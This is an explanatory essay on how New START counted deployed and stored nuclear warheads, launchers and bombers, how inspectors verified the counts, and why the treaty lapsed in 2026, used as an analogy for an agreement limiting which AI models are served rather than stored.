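# New START's deployed and non-deployed counting rules as a precedent for limits on served AI models

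## What New START limited, and what it means to store or serve an AI model

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited their long-range nuclear weapons from 5 February 2011 until it expired on 5 February 2026. It replaced the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). The treaty capped the nuclear warheads each country had mounted on missiles, but not those it kept in storage. An agreement on artificial intelligence might draw a similar line, because a trained AI model can also be stored, as a file on a disk, or used, by running it on thousands of chips to answer requests. Whether that line would hold for AI depends a good deal on how it worked for missiles, where it relied on careful definitions.

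### The weapons and their parts

The treaty covered "strategic offensive arms", the long-range weapons each country could use to strike the other's homeland. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are kept in underground silos or carried on large vehicles. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are kept in tubes in a submarine's hull. Heavy bombers are long-range aircraft equipped for nuclear bombs or nuclear cruise missiles. Each country could choose its own mix of the three.

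The negotiators counted missiles and launchers separately. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that holds and fires a missile, so a submarine with twenty tubes has twenty launchers even if every tube is empty. Each missile carries one or more reentry vehicles at its tip. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), a guide for members of the US Congress, describes a reentry vehicle as a cone-shaped container that protects a warhead from heat on its way back through the atmosphere. Each reentry vehicle holds one warhead, so a missile has as many warheads as reentry vehicles.

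Most of the treaty depended on the definition of "deployed". The Protocol, a rulebook attached to the main text, defined it by where an object was and what it was for. An ICBM launcher was deployed if it contained a missile and was not set aside for testing, training or space launch. A submarine tube was deployed if it contained a missile and the submarine was operational. A missile was deployed if it was in a deployed launcher. Removing a missile from a silo therefore made both the missile and the silo non-deployed. A bomber was deployed if it was equipped for nuclear weapons and was neither a test aircraft nor at a repair or production facility. These definitions did not depend on how alert the crews were or whether anyone meant to fire.

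The United States and Russia had already tried a limit without such definitions in the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which capped deployed strategic warheads but did not define the term. Each government then adopted its own definition, according to the Congressional Research Service, and they counted different things.

### The three limits

Article II of New START set three limits. The United States and Russia had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to meet them. The last column here gives the US figures for September 2017, shortly before that deadline, and they show how the limits worked together. The figures come from *New START Data* by Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists.

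| Items counted | Limit | United States, September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, deployed SLBMs and deployed heavy bombers | 700 | 660 |
| Warheads on deployed ICBMs and SLBMs, plus nuclear warheads counted for deployed heavy bombers | 1,550 | 1,393 |
| Deployed and non-deployed ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers | 800 | 800 |

Article III's counting rules set how much each object counted toward a limit. A missile counted as one warhead for each reentry vehicle actually on it, and inspectors could choose a missile and check the number. A bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. Arms controllers call this second method attribution. The parties agree on a fixed number because nobody will check the actual load.

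New START capped deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers together at 800, with no separate cap on non-deployed ones. People often subtract the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers from the 800 and wrongly conclude that each country could keep at most 100 non-deployed launchers and bombers. A country that deployed fewer than 700 could hold more than 100 in reserve, as the United States did. It had 660 deployed missiles and bombers and a total of 800 launchers and bombers. Because every deployed missile occupies one deployed launcher, 140 of those launchers and bombers were non-deployed. A separate cap of 100 would have put the United States 40 over, but Kristensen reported that it had just come into compliance with the treaty, mainly by removing bombers from the nuclear role and reducing the launch tubes on its Ohio-class submarines.

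In the same month, Russia had only 505 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the limit, but its 1,561 warheads were 11 over the limit five months before the deadline. Russia had about three counted warheads for each deployed missile or bomber, compared with about two for the United States. The launcher limit therefore constrained the United States and the warhead limit constrained Russia, so a treaty with only one of the three limits would have required little of one country.

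The table has no row for warheads in storage because the treaty set no limit on them. Kristensen estimated the American military stockpile at 4,000 warheads and the Russian one at 4,300, with thousands more retired warheads on each side. The 1,393 that the United States declared came to roughly a third of its stockpile. The fraction is approximate because each bomber counted as one warhead and the stockpile included shorter-range weapons, which the treaty did not cover. Still, well over half of the usable American warheads were lawfully outside the count. Spare missiles had no numerical cap either, but the parties had to keep them at known types of facility and notify each other when they moved them, which kept the spares visible. The ceiling of 800 was partly meant to make spare missiles less useful, since a missile cannot be launched without a launcher.

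The distinction between mounted and stored warheads was a premise of the New START negotiations. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev set the subject of the talks in a joint statement in April 2009, a year before they signed the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, their wording indicated that the treaty would not cover missile defences, shorter-range nuclear weapons or non-deployed stockpiles. In July 2009 they narrowed the limits to between 500 and 1,100 delivery vehicles and between 1,500 and 1,675 warheads, and the final limits fell within those ranges.

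### From signature to expiry

The American and Russian presidents signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Both countries announced that they had met the limits by 5 February 2018. On 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, they extended it by five years, the most it allowed. Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending implementation. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the central limits for one year after expiry if the United States did the same, but the two governments reached no agreement, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. These dates come from *New START at a Glance* (2026), a fact sheet by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours such treaties.

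Accounts differ slightly on what happened to Putin's offer, though the practical result was the same. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet, the United States did not respond. Daryl Kimball, who heads the association, wrote in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Donald Trump turned the offer down.

There was a serious case for not accepting Putin's offer. Weaver (2026), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, argued that China's build-up would soon leave the United States facing two nuclear peers, and that a force sized for Russia alone would no longer be enough. Russia's suspension had also ended data notifications and inspections, and Putin did not propose to restore them, so Washington would have been accepting limits it could not verify. Russia was also developing two nuclear-armed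 weapons that could reach the United States but did not fall under the treaty, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. Weaver granted that an extension might hold off a near-term Russian upload, which means moving stored warheads onto missiles or bombers that have room for them.

Neither country seems to have added warheads to its existing missiles so far. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) found no sign in late September 2026 that either had deployed extra warheads or launchers, though US officials denied any informal deal to keep to the old numbers. This is weaker evidence than it would have been under the treaty. Each country still has its national technical means, the treaty's term for satellites and other remote sensing, but these are much better at finding silos and submarines than at finding a second warhead under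 the nose cone of a missile already in its silo.

As of December 2026 no negotiations are under way. In October the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that contact with Washington on arms control amounted to occasional meetings of officials on the margins of multilateral events (Mironov, *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*, Vesti, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of its kind. Their joint declaration repeated an old formula, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, The Korea Times, 2026), and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. According to the same report, the declaration gave no time frame and the leaders announced no plans for arms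 control talks. Ryabkov told reporters the next day that the summit might be a starting point, but that there were no grounds for expecting formal talks soon, whether with the United States alone or with China as well (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026).

There is weak evidence pointing the other way. China has long refused to discuss limits until the two larger powers make deep cuts, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks at Shenzhen left out that condition.

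The reasons the treaty lapsed matter for the AI question. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's arsenal as key obstacles to an extension. Neither is a fault in how the parties counted warheads. Weaver's complaint about the new Russian weapons is closer to being one, because it concerns what the treaty's definitions failed to cover. An agreement on AI would have the same problem with systems its drafters had not imagined.

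### Stored, loaded, served and released models

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model outputs for a given input. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

The file does nothing until someone runs the calculation it describes. For a large model, that takes specialised chips called accelerators, the best known of which is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Developers use accelerators both to train models and to run them. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference.

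A stored model has its weights on a disk and not on any accelerator, and in that condition it cannot answer anyone. When an operator reads one complete set of weights into accelerator memory, the result is a loaded copy, ready to answer requests. One copy of a large model may need the memory of several accelerators, and an operator with enough of them can load many copies of the same model. A served model is one with at least one loaded copy answering requests. The requests may come from paying customers, or from the developer's own staff and the software agents they have set to work. A released model is a served model that people outside the developer can use. (Publishing the weights for anyone to download is something else again, since it puts the file on machines that the developer does not control.)

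An agreement might cap the models that are served without limiting stored ones. Few authors have compared this directly with New START, so the comparison here is by analogy. A stored model resembles a warhead in a bunker, a loaded copy resembles a warhead on a missile, and accelerators partly serve as launchers. As with New START, the appeal is that deployment is easier to inspect than storage. Inspectors enforcing a ban on stored models would have to look for files that fit on a pocket-sized drive, while serving a large model to many users takes buildings full of chips that draw a great deal of power.

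The analogy between deployed warheads and served models is imperfect. Mounting a warhead on a missile takes it out of storage, but a model's weights stay on the disk after an operator loads them, and the operator can load them again on other machines. New START also counted missiles that were ready for use, even if nobody had fired them. By that logic, a loaded but idle copy of a model should count too, and a cap on "served" models that ignored idle copies would be looser than the treaty was. A limit must also specify what it counts. One company might serve ten thousand copies of one model while another serves a single copy of each of fifty models, and a limit on the number of models would restrict the second company more. The treaty's negotiators faced a similar problem with missiles that carried different numbers of warheads, and dealt with it by counting missiles and warheads separately.

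## Missile warheads counted as loaded and checked by inspectors

New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile. START I had avoided this because satellites could not show the number and a maintenance crew could change it. The rule was therefore only as reliable as the inspections, so each government had to let the other's inspectors count reentry vehicles from within a few metres of an armed nuclear missile.

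### Fixed numbers and actual loads

Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union attributed an agreed number of warheads to each type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as that number even if it carried fewer. The Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, according to the Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), a critical assessment from a conservative Washington think tank. An SS-18 carrying six reentry vehicles would have added ten to the START I total and six to the New START total.

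The fixed numbers came partly from flight tests. *Verification of New START* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2010) explains that each type of missile counted for the most warheads it had carried in tests. Each government worked this out partly from telemetry, the technical data a missile sends back in flight. START I inspectors counted reentry vehicles only to confirm that a missile had no more than the number for its type. New START inspectors had an exact number to check for each missile, so one reentry vehicle too many or too few was a discrepancy.

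Once both countries began taking warheads off their missiles, attribution overstated how many they had deployed. The last START I data exchange, in July 2009, listed more than 5,900 deployed US warheads, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200. Some of the excess arose because START I counted launchers as containing missiles whether or not they did. A cap of 1,550 would have been hard to negotiate using these figures, and a government that kept its missiles but put fewer warheads on them would have received no credit for the reduction.

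A weakness of the actual-load rule is that it describes today's loading but gives little indication of next year's. All 400 deployed American ICBMs carry a single warhead, so New START counted 400 warheads. About half of the missiles could carry three, according to *The Aftermath*, which the Federation of American Scientists wrote as the treaty expired. A rule that attributed three warheads to each of those missiles would have overstated the current force, but it would have counted the spare capacity toward the limit.

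New START counted each reentry vehicle as one warhead, whether it carried a nuclear weapon or a conventional explosive. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, prepared for the Senate, describes "warhead" as a unit of account. Counting this way made the inspectors' job much easier, because they never had to establish that a reentry vehicle held a nuclear weapon.

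The one exception was for decoys and ballast, which a missile's front section may carry alongside its reentry vehicles. These did not count as long as the missile had at least one nuclear-armed reentry vehicle. The negotiators assumed there was no military reason to mix nuclear and conventional reentry vehicles on one missile, so anything else on a nuclear missile was presumably harmless. Inspectors still needed a way to confirm that a supposed decoy was not a warhead.

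### What each government declared

The treaty required many declarations, and inspectors tested these instead of trying to count all the other side's warheads. Twice a year, each government declared its total number of warheads on deployed ICBMs, its total on deployed SLBMs, and the number at each missile and submarine base, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

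Between these updates, the two countries notified each other of changes. When a crew took a missile out of its launcher, even for maintenance, the government had five days to report that the missile and the launcher had become non-deployed. It also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which gave the other country a chance to watch the departure by satellite.

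Every missile also had a unique identifier, and the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the procedures for marking and checking it. The owner marked each missile using its own technology and could not change the mark afterwards. The owner also put the mark on the missile's canister, if it had one, and on or near the launcher once the missile was deployed. Inspectors could read the identifiers of the missile they had chosen and of any non-deployed missiles at the base. If they found an identifier that was missing from the database or belonged at another base, they had evidence of a false declaration even before counting warheads.

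### How inspectors counted the warheads on one missile

Under the treaty, each government could carry out up to ten Type One inspections a year at missile, submarine and bomber bases, and up to eight Type Two inspections, mostly at places that held only non-deployed items. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the host received at least 32 hours' notice of a Type One inspection. The notice did not name the base, but the host could narrow the possibilities from the team's point of entry, because each country had two and each served a particular group of sites.

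The team had at most ten inspectors. Within four hours of landing, its leader told the host in writing which base they would visit. The host then had one hour to freeze the base, after which nobody could remove missiles, open a closed silo door or submarine hatch, start loading or unloading reentry vehicles, or sail a submarine out of the surrounding waters. The host had to get the inspectors to the base within 24 hours of the leader naming it.

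When the inspectors arrived, their escort gave them a written list with the number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile. The team leader chose one missile to inspect only after receiving the list. This order mattered because the host had to commit to a number for every missile on the list without knowing which one the inspectors would open. If the host had heard the choice first, it would have needed to be honest about only that missile.

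A host country might also have moved most of a base's missiles elsewhere. If fewer than half of a base's deployed ICBMs were present, or fewer than 30% of a submarine base's deployed SLBMs, the inspection team could switch to another base or leave without using up one of its ten inspections.

The rest of the procedure was meant to prevent substitution. At a silo, the inspectors checked the coordinates with a satellite receiver to confirm it was the right one. They watched it from no more than 50 metres away, unless the escort and the team leader agreed that a more distant spot gave a better view. From the moment the door opened, they could keep the silo, or any vehicle that took the front section away, in constant view. The escort had to satisfy them that other vehicles entering or leaving held no reentry vehicles.

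The host could prepare the front section out of the inspectors' sight, in the silo, in a vehicle or in a special room. If it used a room, the inspectors first searched the room for stray reentry vehicles, then watched or sealed the exits. When the front section was ready, each inspector had up to 15 minutes to view it from no more than five metres away and count the reentry vehicles. Afterwards they could search the room again, including the space under the missile's nose cone, in case someone had removed a reentry vehicle and left it there.

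Inspectors usually saw the reentry vehicles under covers. The host could cover them and the platform that held them to protect what the Arms Control Association calls sensitive information. The size and shape of a reentry vehicle can reveal something about the warhead inside. The inspection annex allowed hard covers with a fixed shape, soft covers, and covers with a hard frame under a soft outer layer. Every cover had to let inspectors tell how many reentry vehicles there were.

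Inspectors could measure a hard cover before the host put it over a reentry vehicle. They could measure the height and base of a framed cover and look at the general shape of a soft one. Without these checks, a host could have hidden two small reentry vehicles under one large cover. Only the host could use a camera. Inspectors therefore left with a reliable count of reentry vehicles and very little other information about the weapon. An AI developer would want roughly the same outcome from an inspection of which models it was running.

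### Testing an object that was not a warhead

If the escort said some objects on the front section were decoys or ballast, the inspectors could ask for proof. The host could choose to use a neutron detector to provide it. Plutonium gives off neutrons continuously, so a plutonium warhead should raise the detector's count above the natural background.

The test in the annex is a small piece of statistics. The escort takes two background readings at least 50 metres from the front section and averages them. Call this average B. The escort then takes two readings beside the object, at a point the inspectors choose, and averages those. The object passes if its average is no higher than

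B + 4√B, rounded up to a whole number.

With a background of 100 counts, the threshold is 100 + (4 × 10) = 140. The square root is there because radiation arrives at random. A count that averages 100 will typically vary by about 10 from one reading to the next, and so will the difference between two averages of two readings each. A harmless object therefore has to come out four standard deviations above the background to fail, which should happen by chance about three times in 100,000. (The two governments agreed on other multipliers for objects that stayed on the missile during the measurement, with shields to block neutrons from the real warheads.)

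If an object passed the test, the inspection report recorded it as non-nuclear and the question was closed. Failing the test did not prove that the object was a warhead. The inspectors recorded the reading, and the two governments could then dispute what it meant.

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, designed the original radiation detectors in the late 1980s for an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles. By the time they built replacements, they were phoning retired suppliers for spare parts. Each government worried about what the other's equipment might detect, and the Russians examined the new model for 30 days before approving it, according to Sandia's *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018).

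The Heritage Foundation objected that the detectors might miss a warhead made with highly enriched uranium, which emits far fewer neutrons than plutonium. A host could then declare a uranium warhead to be a decoy and pass the test. The Foundation cited evidence about portal monitors, the fixed scanners that vehicles and cargo pass through, rather than about a detector a few centimetres from its target. The physical weakness is still real, and the formula does not correct for it.

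### The odds of catching an overloaded missile

Ten missiles a year is a small sample, so what matters is whether a government tempted to cheat would accept the risk. Suppose it secretly overloads 5% of its missiles and the inspectors pick ten at random. Each pick has a 95% chance of landing on an honest missile. The chance that all ten are honest is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%, so the chance of catching at least one overloaded missile is

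1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

If a share p of the missiles is overloaded and inspectors pick n of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same arithmetic applies to any random check of declarations, including checks of sampled AI model outputs. The table assumes that cheating stays at the same level from year to year.

| Share of missiles overloaded | Ten picks (one year) | Twenty picks (two years) | Fifty picks (five years) |
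|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99% |

Whether 40% is high or low depends on what the cheater gains. A government that put one extra warhead on 5% of its 500 missiles would gain 25 warheads, less than 2% of the limit of 1,550. It would run a 40% risk of exposure every year for an advantage that would be hard to notice in a war. The State Department makes the milder claim that the risk of detection can deter a government from giving false numbers.

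The formula simplifies several things, including how inspectors chose missiles. They had to choose a base first, and bases differ in size. Suppose 150 of the 500 missiles are at one large base and all 25 overloaded missiles are among them. One visit to that base has a 25 in 150 chance, or 17%, of finding one. The treaty let inspectors visit the same base twice in a year, which raises the chance to 31%. If the same 25 missiles were at a base of 50, a single visit would have a 50% chance of finding one. A careful cheater would therefore put the extra warheads at its largest base.

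Inspectors also used some of the ten inspections on bomber bases, where there were no missiles to count, and they could not inspect missiles on a submarine at sea until it returned to port. But they could use satellite pictures or an odd pattern of notifications to pick the base that looked most suspicious, instead of choosing at random.

Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists, who used the same arithmetic in 2010 to defend the treaty, described the warhead number for each missile as part of the data exchange. But according to the State Department, the twice-yearly exchange gave totals for each base, and the host handed over the missile-by-missile list only when an inspection began. A host that learned inspectors were coming to an overloaded base could therefore give them an honest list. The count on the chosen missile would then match the list, and the cheating would show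 up only as a mismatch between the list and the total the host had previously declared for that base. That mismatch would reveal all the extra warheads at the base at once, but the earlier total might be several months old, and the host could say that the loading had changed since then.

### The argument over ten inspections a year

Critics in 2010 objected that New START allowed only 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I. The Heritage Foundation argued that this was backwards, because the same hidden advantage matters more when declared forces are smaller. It also complained that the host now had 24 hours to prepare after learning which base the inspectors had chosen, up from nine under START I.

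The treaty's defenders replied that the two inspection totals were not comparable. A Type One inspection combined two START I inspections, one that checked the data for a base and one that counted reentry vehicles. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted ten of these plus eight Type Two inspections as equivalent to the 28 under START I. The number of sites had also fallen, from about 70 across the former Soviet Union to 35 in Russia, so American inspectors could visit a larger share of them each year.

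This answer is good for bases but weaker for warheads, because each Type One inspection still opened only one missile. The sample size n in the sampling formula stays at ten, however many other things the inspectors check on the same trip.

Oelrich offers the better defence of the warhead inspections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) quotes him against the claim that ten inspections were too few. He accepted that ten missiles could not give a statistical picture of the Russian force, but argued that the inspections were meant to test whether Russia's declarations were true. If Russia overloaded 10% of its missiles, ten inspections would have about a two-thirds chance of catching it. If it overloaded 20%, the chance was about 90%. He chose 10% as his example because he doubted that a change of that size in the number of weapons would make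 any military difference.

The longer preparation time is harder to assess. The American analysis of the treaty attributes the 24 hours to the needs of safe transport and the possibility of bad weather. The freeze took effect long before the inspectors arrived, and it gave some protection at silos, because a crew cannot remove a reentry vehicle without opening the silo door, which a satellite might see. A mobile missile inside a shelter is much easier to work on unobserved.

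Heritage also objected that the New START negotiators set no maximum size for warhead covers, even though the State Department had found in 2005 that some of the covers Russia used under START I were too large for inspectors to be sure of the count. The right to measure covers helps, but it does not tell inspectors what to do about one that is too big. Heritage further noted that inspectors could not choose a mobile launcher for a warhead count while it was at a maintenance facility, and warned that Russia might label whole bases as maintenance facilities to keep them closed to these counts. That warning was a guess, made in June 2010 before either government had filled in the treaty's database.

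Its larger worry was that Russia might never declare some missiles, which inspectors could not discover by counting reentry vehicles on declared ones. Under START I, American monitors watched the gates of the Votkinsk factory, where Russia builds mobile missiles, but New START did not provide for them. The Union of Concerned Scientists noted that the Bush administration had already agreed to give up the monitoring and that Russia refused to restore it. The 48-hour notice before a missile left the factory was a partial substitute.

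Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, told the Senate that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating or breakout" because of the verification system and because the American force could survive an attack and had room to respond. He did not claim that inspections would catch everything. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said that if Russia cheated, the United States could respond by putting its own reserve warheads back on its missiles. A good part of the case for ten inspections therefore rested on the weapons the United States had kept outside the count. With a limit of 1,550 warheads each, Gates's argument seems right, since a few dozen extra would have changed little. Heritage's argument would be stronger if the limit were, say, 200.

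### Inspections and findings from 2011 to 2024

The first American inspection team arrived in Russia on 13 April 2011, according to the State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011). The department's later *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that each country used all 18 of its inspections that year. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal survey published for the American Society of International Law, gives combined totals of 328 inspections and 25,449 notifications by February 2023. There were no inspections after March 2020, so the 328 took place over about nine years. Two quotas of 18 a year over nine years come to 324, so both governments used practically every inspection they had.

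The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia that it intended to inspect a site. Russia responded by exempting all of its facilities under a clause that allowed temporary exemptions. It said that American visa and travel restrictions were keeping its own inspectors out of the United States. The United States replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming, and that the clause was for particular problems at particular sites.

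The *Article-by-Article Analysis* supports the American reading of the clause. Its examples are a natural disaster at a facility and an air base busy with an unrelated military operation, and it records an understanding that exemptions would be infrequent. It is an American document, but it dates from the treaty's ratification, long before this dispute.

In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's summary, the department also found that Russia was probably under the warhead limit of 1,550 at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant.

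When Russia suspended its participation the following month, it also stopped sending data updates and notifications, although it promised to stay within the limits. The United States stopped sharing its own data in March and its notifications in June. The State Department (2023) also announced that it would no longer facilitate Russian inspections on American territory.

After that, the US government had much less information for judging Russia's compliance. In three consecutive annual reports, it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit, though it never found that Russia had broken out of the treaty's limits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. The State Department went furthest in its report on 2024, concluding that Russia had probably been near the 1,550-warhead limit for long stretches of that year and might at times have gone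 slightly over. It also had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale.

The 2024 finding is weaker than an accusation that Russia cheated, and Russia's closeness to the limit helps explain why. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. At that level, ordinary maintenance is enough to cause a breach. When a submarine's missiles are removed for a long overhaul, their warheads leave the count until the crew reloads the submarine. Under the treaty, Russia would have notified the United States of these changes. Without those notifications, American analysts had to infer the number from national technical means, which the Federation of American Scientists identifies as the basis for the finding. The details are in a classified annex.

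Inspections alone would probably not have settled the question. If Russia had put one extra warhead on each of 20 missiles in a force of 500, inspectors checking ten missiles at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding any of the extra warheads. The State Department conceded that even data updates, notifications and inspections together would not have removed all uncertainty about Russia's exact warhead count. But they would have provided a Russian figure for each base and each missile there, which inspectors could have tried to disprove. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it intended to keep to the limits, but declined to discuss the American concerns or provide any information about them.

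## Bombers counted as one warhead each

New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. The same rule would have counted zero warheads for every bomber, because neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. The weapons were stored on or near the air bases, and crews would load them only in a crisis or for an exercise.

The obvious alternative was to count the weapons in storage, but that would have required sending inspectors into the bunkers, which neither military had experience with. American bomber bases also stored some spare warheads for land-based missiles, so inspectors would have needed a way to tell which weapons were for the bombers.

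The negotiators resorted to an attribution rule in Article III of the treaty: "One nuclear warhead shall be counted for each deployed heavy bomber." The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* presents this as a balance, since the bombers were normally empty but could still deliver the weapons stored nearby.

Inspectors visited air bases, but no weapon they found there could change the warhead total. The host told them how many nuclear weapons were on each bomber at the base, and they chose up to three aircraft to check, looking under the wings and into the weapons bay. A bomber carrying a dozen declared cruise missiles still counted as one warhead. Inspectors could enter other buildings only to check for hidden bombers, and the treaty's size criteria barred them from any bunker too small to hold an aircraft.

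### Three rules for the same aircraft

The United States and Russia had already tried two other ways of counting bombers. The US State Department's text of START I counts a bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads if it was American and eight if it was Soviet, and any other nuclear bomber as one. Ten and eight were half the number of these missiles the treaty allowed on each bomber, which was 20 for an American one and 16 for a Soviet one.

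This discount had a ceiling. Only the first 150 American cruise-missile bombers counted as ten, and only the first 180 Soviet ones as eight. Beyond that, each bomber counted as the largest number of cruise missiles that any aircraft of its type and variant was equipped to carry. An extra B-52H would have counted as 20, even if that particular aircraft had fittings for only 12. The US government's analysis of START I, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, describes the ceiling as a compromise to ease Soviet worries about undercounting. It also let both governments work out the largest number of weapons the discount could hide:

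- United States: 150 × (20 − 10) = 1,500
- Soviet Union: 180 × (16 − 8) = 1,440

The two countries therefore had different counting numbers but received roughly equal concessions.

START I could use fixed numbers because each government could check what a bomber was built to carry. At special exhibitions, the owner showed the other country the maximum number of cruise missiles each type was equipped to carry. To keep cruise missiles off bombers that counted as one warhead, the treaty required those bombers to be distinguishable from cruise-missile bombers and to use separate bases. Cruise missiles also had to be stored at least 100 kilometres from the one-warhead bombers' bases.

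According to *Nuclear Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service report on the Moscow Treaty, START I's bomber counting rules allowed the United States to deploy about 7,100 warheads under a limit of 6,000. Russia had fewer bomber weapons, so its real number was closer to 6,000.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 left "deployed" undefined. Under it, the United States counted "operationally deployed" warheads, which included nuclear weapons loaded on bombers or stored at bomber bases, except for a small number of spares. Of the three rules, this came closest to counting real weapons, but the treaty had no inspections, and Russia did not count the weapons at its own bomber bases.

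The American definition also depended on where a weapon was, so moving it changed the count. Kristensen reported in 2010 that the United States had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from bomber bases to central storage over the previous five years. This removed them from the total without dismantling them. Under New START, a weapon's location no longer affected the count, because only the aircraft counted.

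In *The "New START" Agreement* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, tested the White House's statement that the treaty cut arsenals by about a third. He took the American nuclear bomber force of the time as 44 B-52s, able to carry 20 weapons each, and 16 B-2s, able to carry 16 each. The treaty counted these 60 bombers as 60 warheads, but they could carry (44 × 20) + (16 × 16) = 1,136 weapons, nearly three-quarters of the limit of 1,550.

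| Counting method | Warheads counted for the 60 bombers |
|---|---|
| Weapons on board on an ordinary day | 0 |
| New START | 60 |
| START I | 456 |
| Full load | 1,136 |

The START I figure, (44 × 10) + 16, assumes that all the B-52s were equipped for cruise missiles and that the B-2s carried only bombs. The table has no row for the American reading of the Moscow Treaty because the result would depend on how many weapons were at the bases that day.

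### How many weapons the rule left out

Ford's figure of 1,136 is the number of weapons the aircraft could carry, and the United States probably had far fewer at its bomber bases. Kristensen, who called New START's rule a "fake" counting rule, estimated that if it had applied in early 2010, the United States would have counted about 1,650 warheads while deploying 2,100, and Russia would have counted about 1,740 while deploying 2,600. The rule would have left about 450 American and 860 Russian weapons uncounted. Together, those 1,310 weapons were more than Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan had combined.

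These estimates are uncertain. Steven Pifer, a retired American diplomat then at the Brookings Institution, published force tables in *Managing the U.S.-Russian Nuclear Relationship* (2011). The tables, based mostly on estimates by Kristensen and a colleague, list 316 weapons for 94 American bombers. On those numbers, the rule would have left 316 − 94 = 222 American weapons uncounted, about half of Kristensen's 450.

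For Russia, the same tables list 838 weapons for 75 bombers, a gap of 763. But the Russian numbers equal exactly 11 weapons for each Tu-95 and 12 for each Tu-160, so they look like an assumed load multiplied by the number of aircraft. If so, nobody outside Russia was estimating how many weapons were actually in the bunkers at Engels, the base near Saratov where Kristensen counted 36 bombers.

Pifer expected that once both countries had met the treaty's limits, each could have 1,800 to 2,000 warheads, 16% to 29% above the limit, while declaring 1,550 or fewer. He suggested that the two governments might want to reconsider the rule in their next treaty.

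Whether this rule undercounts depends on what "deployed" means. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) points out that if only loaded weapons are deployed, counting an empty bomber as one warhead is an overcount. That is correct but not much help to a government worried about an attack, which wants to know how many warheads the bombers could deliver after a day's work at the base. Counting an empty bomber as one is closer to that number than counting it as zero.

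### Who wanted the number one

American officials told Kristensen that the United States had wanted to count the actual weapons and that Russia refused to allow inspections of the storage bunkers. A Russian account, Semenov's *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (2021), drew on leaked American diplomatic cables and also found that the United States pressed for actual counts, with checks at storage sites. Russia declined, citing technical and financial difficulties. Both accounts depend on what American officials said or wrote, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

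The closed bunkers explain why the negotiators needed a fixed number, but not why that number was one. Kristensen asked why it could not have been ten, as in START I, or 12, about the middle of the range the bombers could carry. Neither number would have required Russia to open a bunker. At a press briefing, someone asked Ellen Tauscher, then the State Department's senior arms control official, the same question, but she talked about the importance of the treaty instead. Pifer called the number "somewhat arbitrary" in *New START: Good News for Arms Control* (2010).

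Counting each bomber as one warhead suited both governments. In Kristensen's view, it helped Russia keep some parity with the United States. It let the United States keep more warheads on missiles and more weapons at bomber bases.

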